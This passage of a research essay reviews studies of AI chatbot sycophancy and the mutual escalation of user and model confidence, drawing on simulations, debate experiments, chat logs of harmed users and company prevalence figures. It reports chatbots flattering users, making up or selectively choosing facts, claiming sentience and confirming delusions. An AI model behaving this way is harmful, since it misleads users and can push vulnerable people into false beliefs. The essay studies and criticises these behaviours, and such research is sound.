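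In another of their studies, 774 people each read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned queries, even though the answers also mentioned the other side. The gap was about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy.

The effect was smaller when people searched Google with their own words. Beliefs about caffeine before the search strongly predicted beliefs after it, but the link was almost as strong when everyone had to use the same balanced query, so the slant of people's own search terms accounted for only a small part of it. Leung and Urminsky measured what people believed rather than how sure they were, and each person usually searched only once. In a conversation, the driver who asks for the symptoms of a worn bearing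 can go on to ask how quickly a worn bearing fails, and accurate answers to both questions will leave out her tyres.

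## Simulated conversations between a rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Simulated conversations can run for hundreds of rounds, compared with only three in the rule-discovery experiment. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who talk to a sycophantic chatbot for 100 rounds and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. When the chatbot always agreed, half of the users became at least 99% sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and making users aware of sycophancy each lowered that share, but neither eliminated the effect. The size of the risk depends heavily on the assumptions that users start out undecided and that they voice each view with a probability equal to their confidence in it.

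### The model

The conversation is about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion drawn at random from her current belief, as in the analysis by Batista and Griffiths.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new facts, such as a study's finding and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
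3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it gives whichever reply most raises the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if the reply is made up.
4. The user updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that a round is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. Every user started with a 50% belief in the falsehood, and a conversation counted as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if that belief reached 99% at any point. The chatbot is not designed to promote either belief, so a spiral can only result from its exchange with the user.

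### Twelve replies to near certainty

The figures in this part, and later ones described as calculated, follow from the model's settings and do not come from Chandra and colleagues.

Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in favor of the side it supports, because 3/5 is 1.5 times 2/5. A user who starts at even odds passes 99% confidence once the replies supporting one side outnumber those supporting the other by 12, which brings her to 99.2%. A lead of 11 brings her to 98.9%.

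Suppose the chatbot always agrees and the user is 60% sure of a claim. She states it 60% of the time, and the reply raises her belief to 69.2%. The other 40% of the time she states the opposite, and the reply lowers it to 50%. On average, her next belief is 61.5%. A user who starts at 40% would drift down to 38.5% on average, so beliefs move away from 50%. The entrenchment test of He and colleagues would detect this drift, which does not occur in Batista and Griffiths's version.

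With a chatbot that always agrees, simulated users take about 17 rounds on average to become 99% sure of one side. Only half of them settle on the truth, which is no more accurate than when they started, so the entire rise in confidence from 50% to 99% is escalation. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion a user first expressed, but that opinion matches the final one only about 74% of the time, because early beliefs can still reverse.

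At lower sycophancy rates, impartial replies pull users towards the truth. A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood states it almost every time, so she hears support for the truth only in 3/5 of impartial rounds. If the sycophancy rate π is above 1/6, most of the replies she receives support the falsehood and sustain her belief. Below 1/6, she would tend to recover, although her conversation still counts as a spiral. Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals than with an impartial chatbot even at a rate of 10%.

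### What the feedback adds

A chatbot that invents facts could mislead people without being sycophantic. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues built a control chatbot that ignores what the user has said and gives random answers at the same rate as the sycophantic chatbot gives sycophantic ones. The control also caused spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more at every rate above zero.

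When every reply is random, about 23% of users (calculated) reach 99% belief in the falsehood at some point in 100 rounds, compared with 50% when every reply agrees with the user. Random replies push a user in both directions, so her belief can move back, whereas sycophantic replies increasingly push her the way she already leans.

This is a feedback loop in which only the user's confidence can escalate. As she becomes more confident, the chatbot supports her view more often, from 60% of replies when she is 60% sure to 99% when she is 99% sure, but its supporting replies don't get stronger. Real chatbots can also change their tone or their position. In logs of real conversations, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user.

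### True facts that mislead

Chandra and colleagues then tested a chatbot that can choose which fact to report but cannot invent one. They also tested "informed" users, who know the chatbot may be sycophantic. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) re-ran parts of the simulation over 50 rounds. With naive users and a chatbot that could invent facts, 44.5% of users spiralled at a sycophancy rate of 80% and 50.6% at a rate of 100%, so the original result does not depend on the full 100 rounds.

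| User | Chatbot | Sycophancy rates with significantly more spirals | Share of users who spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent facts | 10% and above | 50% when it always agrees |
| Naive | Selects true facts | 10% and above | Up to about 15% when always sycophantic (calculated) |
| Informed | May invent facts | 10% to 50% | Under 0.2% at every rate (Konigsberg) |
| Informed | Selects true facts | 20% and above | At most about 1%, averaged over rates (calculated) |

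A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user with true facts by choosing which ones to report. Only 40% of facts support the falsehood, but when a user states it, the chatbot can choose between two facts and report one that supports her. At least one of the two does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so she hears support for the falsehood in that share of sycophantic rounds. She assumes the facts she hears are a fair sample.

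If every round is sycophantic, about 15% of naive users eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood. If half the rounds are sycophantic, the share is about 6%, or 31% if the chatbot may invent facts. These calculations assume an unlimited conversation, and the shares would be somewhat lower after 100 rounds. In the fully sycophantic case, the other 85% of users learn the truth. Accuracy across all users therefore rises from 50% to about 85% while confidence rises to 99%, so most of the increase in confidence is warranted and about 14 points are escalation.

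Chandra and colleagues used two facts per round for convenience, which makes the remedy look more effective than it would be with more facts. With five facts to choose from, the chatbot could find support for the falsehood 92% of the time, and with ten, 99% of the time. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than ten, so if it always picked the most agreeable fact, it could mislead a naive user almost as badly as a chatbot that made things up.

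### Users who know about sycophancy

The informed user does not know the sycophancy rate, so she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She then uses the chatbot's replies to infer both the rate and whether the claim is true.

Suppose the user knows that half the rounds are sycophantic and that the chatbot may invent facts. A reply that agrees with her multiplies her odds by only 1.14, because she would get agreement in a sycophantic round whatever the evidence. Contradiction still shifts her odds by the full factor of 1.5, since it can only come from an impartial round. If she learns that the chatbot always agrees, she gives its replies no weight and stays at 50%.

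Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate, but did not eliminate them, because the user cannot tell which replies were sycophantic. With a chatbot that may invent facts, the risk declines once the sycophancy rate reaches about 60%, since constant agreement is easy to notice. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that only selects true facts than with one that may invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect than invention. Another possible reason is that selected facts are still informative, so the user is right to keep listening. At a sycophancy rate of one half, an agreeing reply from this chatbot multiplies the user's odds that she is right by about 1.38, which makes an unlucky run of replies more likely to lead her to a false belief.

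Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It shows how someone who controls which evidence is produced can influence a rational person, even one who knows how that evidence is produced. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, but each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60.

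The prosecutor benefits from a low threshold, and a threshold of 99% makes misleading someone much harder. If a claim is true in half of the conversations and false in the other half, and users understand how the replies are produced, then among those who become 99% sure of the claim, at most one is wrong for every 99 who are right. So no more than 1/99 of the users in the false-claim conversations, about 1%, can ever become that sure of it. For an informed user who is still learning the sycophancy rate, this limit applies to the average over the rates she considers possible, and her chance of being misled can exceed it at some of them.

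The informed user is therefore not overconfident on average, and most of her spirals are the rare mistakes that anyone well calibrated at 99% will make. Even with an impartial chatbot, about 0.8% of naive users (calculated) would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." That is fair, but these results support warnings more than they undermine them. The drawback of warnings is that a suspicious user also learns less from a partly honest chatbot.

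### Starting beliefs

A 50% starting point suits an open question, but people who come to hold outlandish beliefs presumably started much lower. The starting point has a large effect in this model. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth reduces spirals without changing the pattern across conditions, but they say little about how steep the reduction is. If a user gives the falsehood a 12% chance at the start, even a chatbot that always agrees will convince her of it only about six times in 10,000 (calculated), because she mostly states the truth and the chatbot agrees with that too.

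This protection comes from the rule for what she says. If she kept bringing up the falsehood because it fascinated or worried her, the same chatbot would convince her in 17 rounds. Someone who asks about a frightening possibility every night can keep hearing support for it without believing it. The simulations explain how an undecided person becomes confident better than they explain how someone comes to believe an unlikely idea. In the second case, what people choose to talk about may matter as much as how often the chatbot agrees.

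A binary claim also can't be partly right or allow for a third answer. In the model, evidence against a worn bearing has to count as evidence for the one alternative, even though the real cause might be a loose heat shield. Konigsberg adds that real beliefs depend on one another, so an error in one could spread to others. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* calls the binary question and the idealized user the biggest caveats, and does not settle how often real people spiral.

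### Outside evidence and the end of the conversation

The simulated users hear only from the chatbot. If a user is nearly certain of a falsehood and the chatbot always agrees, she would need about five independent facts of ordinary quality per round to stop her belief from rising (calculated). Stronger evidence works much faster. Suppose a driver is 99.2% sure that her wheel bearing is worn, after receiving 12 more replies that support this belief than oppose it. If a mechanic whose inspections are right 99% of the time then finds nothing wrong with the bearing, her belief should fall to about 57%.

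Users in the model also stay for all 100 rounds. Nobody who starts at 50% can pass 99% in fewer than 12 rounds, so shorter chats are safe by this definition, though six agreeing replies in a row already take a user to 92%. The rise in confidence also depends on the chatbot having new facts to offer. If its later replies only restate the earlier ones, as they did with the hum from the driver's car, a rational user should give them no weight.

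The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that a user can spiral without faulty reasoning. They don't show that real people will fare worse than the simulated users. Chandra and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how well real people could resist sycophancy. The naive user reasons correctly from a false assumption, and a real person who distrusts flattery could easily do better. Someone who ignores the chatbot entirely never spirals, however irrational that may be.

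The sycophancy rate of current chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% as a rough guide. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's points supported the user's leaning. If users' leanings are right half the time, the model would match that share at a sycophancy rate of about 24% for a chatbot that invents facts, or 50% for one that selects from two true facts (calculated).

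### Extensions of the model

Other researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, so far mostly in theory. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat the user's belief as log-odds that change continuously. In the simplest case, where neither side has a head start, the equation is:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

H is the log-odds of the false belief. The feedback strength a is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery, much like the product of weights in the echo formula for Ana and Ben. The second term pulls the belief back towards 50%, at a speed set by r. If a is below 2r, the belief returns to 50%. If a is above 2r, even the slightest leaning grows until the two terms balance. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, they balance at about 90% confidence (calculated). Strong, genuine outside evidence can still reverse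 the belief.

The tipping point, however, depends on the assumption that the user's confidence drifts back towards the middle. A Bayesian user doesn't become less sure merely because time passes. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, honest replies counteract the escalation instead, which is why the rate of 1/6 plays a role similar to that of the tipping point.

The sycophancy rate may change during a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the rate responds to the user's approval. It is doubtful that approval would keep raising the rate, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. However, people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

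Companies might have a reason to build agreeable chatbots even if agreement earned them nothing. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making at least some answers sycophantic. If they check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating, pushing answers away from what users believe. Checking only surprising answers would be a particularly bad habit for the simulated user, because the replies that agree with her drive the spiral.

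Two extensions add other people. In Konigsberg's, the user talks for ten rounds to a listener who takes her reports at face value. When the user's chatbot was fully sycophantic rather than impartial, the listener's average belief in the truth was 11.4 points lower if the user was naive and 9.8 points lower if she was informed. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but hardly protect anyone else, because their moderate views raise no suspicion, but the listener in the model never suspects anyone. The average also doesn't distinguish informed users who have learned nothing and stay near 50% from naive users who are split between opposite certainties and average about 50%. The informed user's listener mostly misses out on information, which is less harmful than hearing a confident falsehood.

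*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models users who influence one another across a social network. A few well-connected "teachers" who move steadily towards the truth can pull the others out of a false belief. If the teachers start out deluded, a few fast ones work better than many slow ones for the same budget. However, the paper assumes that these teachers then learn the truth and that nobody can talk them out of it.

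## Tracking both sides of the same conversation

To show mutual escalation, a study has to record how sure the person and the model each are of the same claim, turn by turn, and show that each one's confidence raises the other's. The closest studies cover both sides of the conversation but don't report how anyone's confidence changed. In an experiment with debates on controversial topics, GPT-4o moved further towards people's opinions than they moved towards its own. In chat logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them, delusional messages from either side tended to precede delusional messages from the other.

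### When confidence runs away

Let u be the user's log-odds for a claim and m the model's. In each exchange, both sides keep part of their own confidence and add a share of the other's:

next u = b·u + c·m

next m = b′·m + c′·u

The weights b and b′ set how much confidence carries over, and c and c′ set how strongly each side responds to the other. The equations have no term for new evidence, so any growth in confidence is escalation.

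If all the weights are positive and b and b′ are below 1, confidence runs away when

c·c′ > (1 − b)(1 − b′)

To see why, suppose the user's log-odds stay fixed at u. In each exchange, the model loses a share 1 − b′ of its log-odds and gains c′·u, so its log-odds settle at c′·u/(1 − b′). If the model then stayed at that level, the user's log-odds would settle at c/(1 − b) times the model's. The effect of the user on the model and back therefore multiplies the user's log-odds by c·c′/((1 − b)(1 − b′)). If this factor is above 1, the user ends up more confident than she started. It plays the same role as w² in the echo between Ana and Ben.

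Suppose the driver and her chatbot are both 60% sure that the wheel bearing is worn, and both keep 80% of their log-odds from one exchange to the next. The threshold for c·c′ is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Weights of 0.1 give a product of 0.01, so confidence fades. Weights of 0.25 give 0.0625, so it grows. (All the figures for the driver in this section are illustrative.)

| Exchanges | Confidence with weights of 0.1 | Confidence with weights of 0.25 |
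|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 54% | 66% |
| 20 | 51% | 75% |
| 50 | 50% | 99% |

With the larger weights, each side keeps 0.8 of its log-odds and gains another 0.25, so they grow by 5% per exchange. With the smaller weights, they shrink by 10%.

A log of only the first few exchanges can show confidence falling even when it will later run away. If the driver starts at 60% and the chatbot at 50%, weights of 0.25 still lead to runaway confidence. But the chatbot's lower confidence first pulls hers down for four exchanges, to just under 57%, and she does not get back above 60% until the fifteenth.

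The condition is also very sensitive to b and b′. A Bayesian user's b is 1, because her confidence doesn't fade by itself. If b and b′ were both 1, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero, and any positive influence in both directions, however weak, would make confidence run away. Measuring only how strongly the two sides respond to each other therefore wouldn't show whether the loop was dangerous.

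Real weights won't stay constant either, and nobody can express much more confidence than "certain". The equations are most useful for working out what a study has to measure. Unlike the equations, the simulated spirals of Chandra and colleagues allowed only the user's confidence to escalate.

### Why two rising lines are not enough

Suppose the driver notices that the hum changes when she turns a corner, which points to a bearing. She becomes surer and tells the chatbot, and its next reply is surer too. The chatbot may have responded only to the detail about corners, in which case it would have given the same reply to a driver who mentioned the detail but sounded doubtful. Yet its confidence rose after hers, just as it would have if her certainty had swayed it.

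The same thing can happen in reverse. If the chatbot finds a recall notice for her model of car, its confidence rises, and hers then rises because she reads the notice. In both cases the two lines would rise together even if c and c′ were zero, and the rise might be warranted.

Statisticians often analyze such sequences with a test that Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past values to the other's own past improves predictions of the other's next value. This rules out some coincidences, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that both parties responded to the same evidence and one received it slightly earlier.

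The test has another weakness when the measurements are noisy. A user's message is an imperfect measure of how sure she is. A chatbot's reply that mirrors her confidence provides a second measure of it, so the reply can help predict her next message even if it has no effect on her.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting one side's stated confidence at random. A coin toss could decide whether the chatbot's reply gives the worn bearing a 60% or a 90% chance, with the same reasons in both versions. Because the toss doesn't depend on the car or the driver's mood, any later difference between the two groups of drivers must come from the stated number.

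The effects should be large enough to detect. The gap between 60% and 90% is 1.79 in log-odds. If a driver would have been 60% confident after the more cautious reply, a weight of 0.1 would make her 64% confident after the confident one, and a weight of 0.25 would make her 70% confident. A few hundred participants in an experiment might well be enough to tell those apart.

That only gives c. To find c′, the experimenter also has to randomise how sure the user sounds to the model, while keeping the evidence in her message the same. It isn't enough to randomise the model's reply and check whether its next reply is also more confident, because a model can read its own earlier text. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence rose because its first answer was visible, with no user involved.

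Experiments on people and AI have mostly measured influence in one direction at a time. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI drew people's confidence towards its own but never responded to them. Sicilia and colleagues varied how sure users sounded, but the users were simulated. Multiplying a weight from one study by a weight from another would be risky because the people, models and questions all differ.

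### A debate that starts from disagreement

The closest experiment with real people and a model that could respond to them is in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a paper by Jiang, Guo and colleagues for CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. They told GPT-4o to take a strong position on the opposite side from the participant.

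One group debated with a standard chatbot, and another with a chatbot that had received a profile of the participant, including their initial opinion and their confidence in it. Each debate lasted at least ten minutes, and participants sent at least five messages. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. People rated their opinions before and after, and GPT-4o rated its own at the end. The researchers converted all the ratings to a five-point scale.

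| | Read a statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83 | 84 | 82 |
| Average change in the person's opinion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average change in the model's opinion | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Gap between them, before and after | 3.4 to 3.4 | 3.5 to 1.7 | 3.5 to 1.6 |

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) gives its final sample as 259, but its three groups add up to 249. The smaller number is probably right, because the preprint's appendix gives sample sizes of 167 and 165 for the comparisons with the control group, and these match the group sizes in the table.

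Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely changed while the model's changed a lot, and that the gap between them roughly halved. The people who debated changed their opinions by 0.12 to 0.18 points more than those who read a statement, and neither difference was significant.

Those averages ignore direction, however, so softening by one point and hardening by one point both count as a change of 1. In the control group, opinions changed by 0.75 points on average, yet the gap did not shrink, so moves towards the statement and away from it must have cancelled out.

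In the standard chatbot group, the gap shrank by 1.75 points, and the model's movement can account for at most 1.19 of them. If the published averages are consistent, people must have moved at least 0.56 points towards the chatbot on average. The same subtraction gives at least 0.41 points for the personalised chatbot. So the chatbots probably influenced people, though less than people influenced the chatbots. The paper's count of individual debates fits this. In 133 of 166 debates, the gap closed without the two sides swapping places. The model moved further in 89 of those 133, the person moved further in 36, and both moved equally in 8.

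GPT-4o's movement is hard to interpret as sycophancy. Its instructions said it might change its stance in response to compelling points. It also started at one end of the scale, so it could only move towards the other side. The researchers had assigned its opinion, whereas the participants were defending their own. When the researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's closing arguments, the model's rating of its own stance exactly matched the majority judgment of two people and GPT-4.1 only 66% of the time.

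Emotional appeals were the most common persuasive strategy among participants, and about 40% of these appeals preceded a shift in the model's stance. When one participant called the sale of location data "dystopian", the model moved towards that view. Such a reaction may be reasonable on a question of values, but with a claim about a wheel bearing, it would let the user's conviction influence the model without any evidence.

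### The missing confidence ratings

Participants rated their confidence before and after the debate, and GPT-4o rated its own on a nine-point scale at the end. Jiang and colleagues report no results for either. Nobody asked the model for a rating at the start, so its change in confidence can't be calculated. The change in participants' confidence could be calculated from the data, which the researchers say they will release.

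Those ratings matter because opinions on a five-point scale reveal little about certainty. Ratings of 8 and 9 on the original nine-point scale both became a 5, so people who moved from 8 to 9 show no change. A participant who held her position while the chatbot conceded points might also have become much surer of it because she seemed to have won the argument.

People may not realise how far a chatbot has moved toward their view during a debate. Compared with the control group, people who debated perceived their views and the chatbot's as growing more similar by 2.3 to 2.9 points on a nine-point scale, or 29% to 36% of its range. The measured gap closed by more, 44% to 48% of the range of a five-point scale. People also rated the personalised chatbot as no more sycophantic than the standard one. If people underestimate how far a chatbot has moved toward their view, they may mistake its later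 agreement for an independent opinion.

### Why the debates cannot settle the question

The coupled equations show why an experiment that starts from disagreement reveals little about what happens when both sides agree. Suppose the driver is 60% sure that the bearing is worn and the chatbot is 60% sure that it isn't. With the runaway weights of 0.25, each side keeps 0.8 of its log-odds in each exchange but loses 0.25 to the other's opposition, which leaves 0.55. After three exchanges, each is less than 52% sure of its original view.

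With the harmless weights of 0.1, they would still be between 53% and 54% sure. Disagreement fades faster when the two sides influence each other more strongly, so a pair whose confidence would keep growing if they started out agreeing looks especially moderate in a debate.

If one side starts out more confident, the pair can reach a compromise before their confidence escalates. Say the driver is 80% sure the bearing is the cause and the chatbot is 70% sure it's something else. With weights of 0.25, both are about 61% sure it's the bearing after ten exchanges. The driver has become less confident, and the chatbot has switched to her view. From then on, both would grow more confident.

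Changes of stance also became rarer for both people and the model as the debates went on, according to a GPT-4.1-based classifier that compared each message with the same speaker's previous one. From about the twenty-first turn, most messages showed no change in stance. A fading loop would produce this pattern, but a potentially explosive loop that started from disagreement could also produce it for a while.

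People may also weigh a chatbot's words differently depending on whose side it takes. Someone debating a chatbot looks for flaws in its arguments, and may accept arguments of the same quality when they support her. But in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where the AI gave only a verdict, people reacted more when it contradicted them. So we can't assume that a weight estimated from disagreement also applies to agreement. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues would need only small changes to test this directly: giving GPT-4o the participant's own opinion, using questions with correct answers, and reporting the confidence ratings.

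### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Chat logs do contain conversations in which both sides support the same belief. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Many of these people came from a support group for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them. Their logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the model was known, 81% of the messages involved GPT-4o and about 12% GPT-5.

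One user became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. The chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics led another user to believe they could see into the future, and they decided to notify space agencies.

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. Gemini 3 Flash then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted.

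| Code | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user has written | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

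Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Their definition is broad enough to include restating the user's point, which can be a harmless way to check understanding. Gross flattery makes up a smaller but still large part of the total.

The percentages may also be too high. Gemini found a match in 49 of 280 randomly chosen pairs of a message and a code, while a majority of three human raters found a match in 25. The errors vary a lot from code to code, so halving every percentage wouldn't correct them.

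In the logs, when a user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to write them.

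The sample cannot show how common such conversations are, because people joined the study after being harmed and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. It also has no comparison group. Many contented users may have received just as much praise, so the 37.5% doesn't show that grand claims cause delusions. Applying the same codes to a random set of long conversations would be a sensible next step.

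### Who influenced whom in the logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* applies a statistical model much like the coupled equations to logs from 19 people, recruited largely through the same support group. It classifies each message by whether it endorses a delusion, defined as an impossible or highly implausible idea. Growing belief in such an idea is almost certainly unwarranted, so accuracy is easier to judge here than in most studies.

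The model predicts the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. Earlier delusional messages from both sides raise those log-odds, and their influence fades over later messages. The first two columns of figures below give the effect of a single delusional message, calculated from the model's average coefficients. The last column is the paper's own estimate of how much each kind of influence added on average across the logs.

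| Influence | Added to the next message | Added over all later messages | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from a user multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, compared with about 1.7 for a delusional message from a chatbot. Chatbots still had more influence on average, mainly because they endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

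The strongest influence was the effect of chatbots' messages on their own later messages. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, which fits the finding that models stick to their earlier answers when those answers are visible to them. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. If that is right, making chatbots less sycophantic would remove only part of the problem, because they would also need to be able to retract what they had written.

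The estimates suggest that delusional talk would come in long bouts that eventually end. After a long, unbroken run of delusional messages on both sides, the average coefficients give a 96% chance that the chatbot's next message will be delusional, but only a 72% chance for the user's. With no such messages so far in the conversation, the chances are 7% for the chatbot and 5% for the user.

The evidence for influence in both directions is weaker than the very good statistical fit suggests. The model gives each person a baseline, but not each conversation. If a user talks about machine consciousness in one chat and dinner in another, delusional messages on both sides will cluster in the first chat, and the model will treat some of that clustering as influence. The model also assumes that the labels are correct, but a majority of human raters agreed with the label on only about two thirds of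 the user messages labelled delusional. A chatbot's reply could therefore serve as the second reading of the user's state described earlier. The researchers warn that hidden causes could affect the results. They also warn that the labels describe what people wrote, not how strongly they believed it, since a user who is 60% convinced can write the same sentence as one who is 99% convinced.

They ruled out an experiment because provoking delusions would be unethical. That is surely right for delusions, but a randomised experiment on beliefs about trivia or car repairs would be harmless.

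### How common it is in ordinary use

Companies that run chatbots can search far more conversations than any group of volunteers can donate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI called the numbers rough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

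These figures count people who may be ill, whatever the cause. They include people who were already manic before opening ChatGPT, even if the chatbot responded well. The figures suggest how many vulnerable people use the product, but not how many it made worse.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. In about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), they found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The second figure is probably too low, since people don't always tell a chatbot what they have come to believe or what they have done about it.

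The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks about their personal life.

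Sharma and colleagues also looked at how the flagged conversations developed. Most conversations escalated when the danger was a distorted view of reality. Users asked for confirmation, received it in words such as "CONFIRMED", and built further claims on it. The chatbot rarely invented things outright. When users instead asked for moral verdicts or for scripts to follow, most conversations stayed at about the same level. So a chatbot can be a bad influence for a long time without the conversation escalating, and escalation seems more typical of beliefs about facts.

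"Escalated" here means the beliefs spread or became more distorted. Claude judged this from summaries of groups of similar conversations, so nobody measured either side's confidence at each turn. The researchers also didn't test whether the user's growing certainty changed Claude's replies.

Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training models on such ratings could encourage the pattern. Among rated conversations, the share with at least moderate risk appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust chatbots with more personal matters.

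Both companies were looking for serious problems, such as signs of psychosis or chatbots confirming delusions. A driver who talks herself into replacing a good wheel bearing while a chatbot goes along with her fits neither description. Everyday escalation of this kind could be far more common than one conversation in 1,300 and still barely show up in these figures.

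## Measuring and correcting a model's confidence at each turn

A model can look well calibrated over whole conversations and still be badly overconfident at one turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues found this in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* when they pressed small open models to change their answers. They trained an add-on network that removed most of the error. A separate team, Zhang, Yang and colleagues, studied conversations in which every turn adds a true clue, so confidence ought to rise. Real conversations mix pressure with true clues, but neither team tested its method in the other's setting.

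### How a pooled score hides a bad turn

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right. Users object to every answer. The chatbot answers again, still with 70% confidence, but now gets only 60 right. It was 10 points underconfident before the objections and 10 points overconfident after them. Across all 200 answers, it was right 70% of the time, so pooling them gives a calibration error of zero.

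The remedy is to calculate the expected calibration error separately for each of the model's replies, numbered T:

ECE@T = Σ (n_Tb / N_T) × |confidence_Tb − accuracy_Tb|

N_T is the number of answers at reply T, and n_Tb is the number of those in confidence band b. The pooled version, ECE@D, is the same sum with the answers from all replies sorted into one set of bands. In the example, ECE@D is 0% even though ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 10%. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated overall.

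Pooling can also make a correction look more effective than it is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 300 questions by looking things up and estimate, at each step, its chance of ending with the right answer. A standard correction fitted to all the steps together cut the pooled error in these estimates from 12.5% to 2.8%, but the error at the worst step was still 26%, more than sampling noise would explain.

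ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so chance differences between the two raise the score for a single turn, especially when few conversations reach that turn. If 20 perfectly calibrated answers all have 70% confidence, their ECE will average about 8%, compared with about 1% for 1,000 such answers (calculated). Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. It needs fewer cases and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

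### Pressing a model to change its answer

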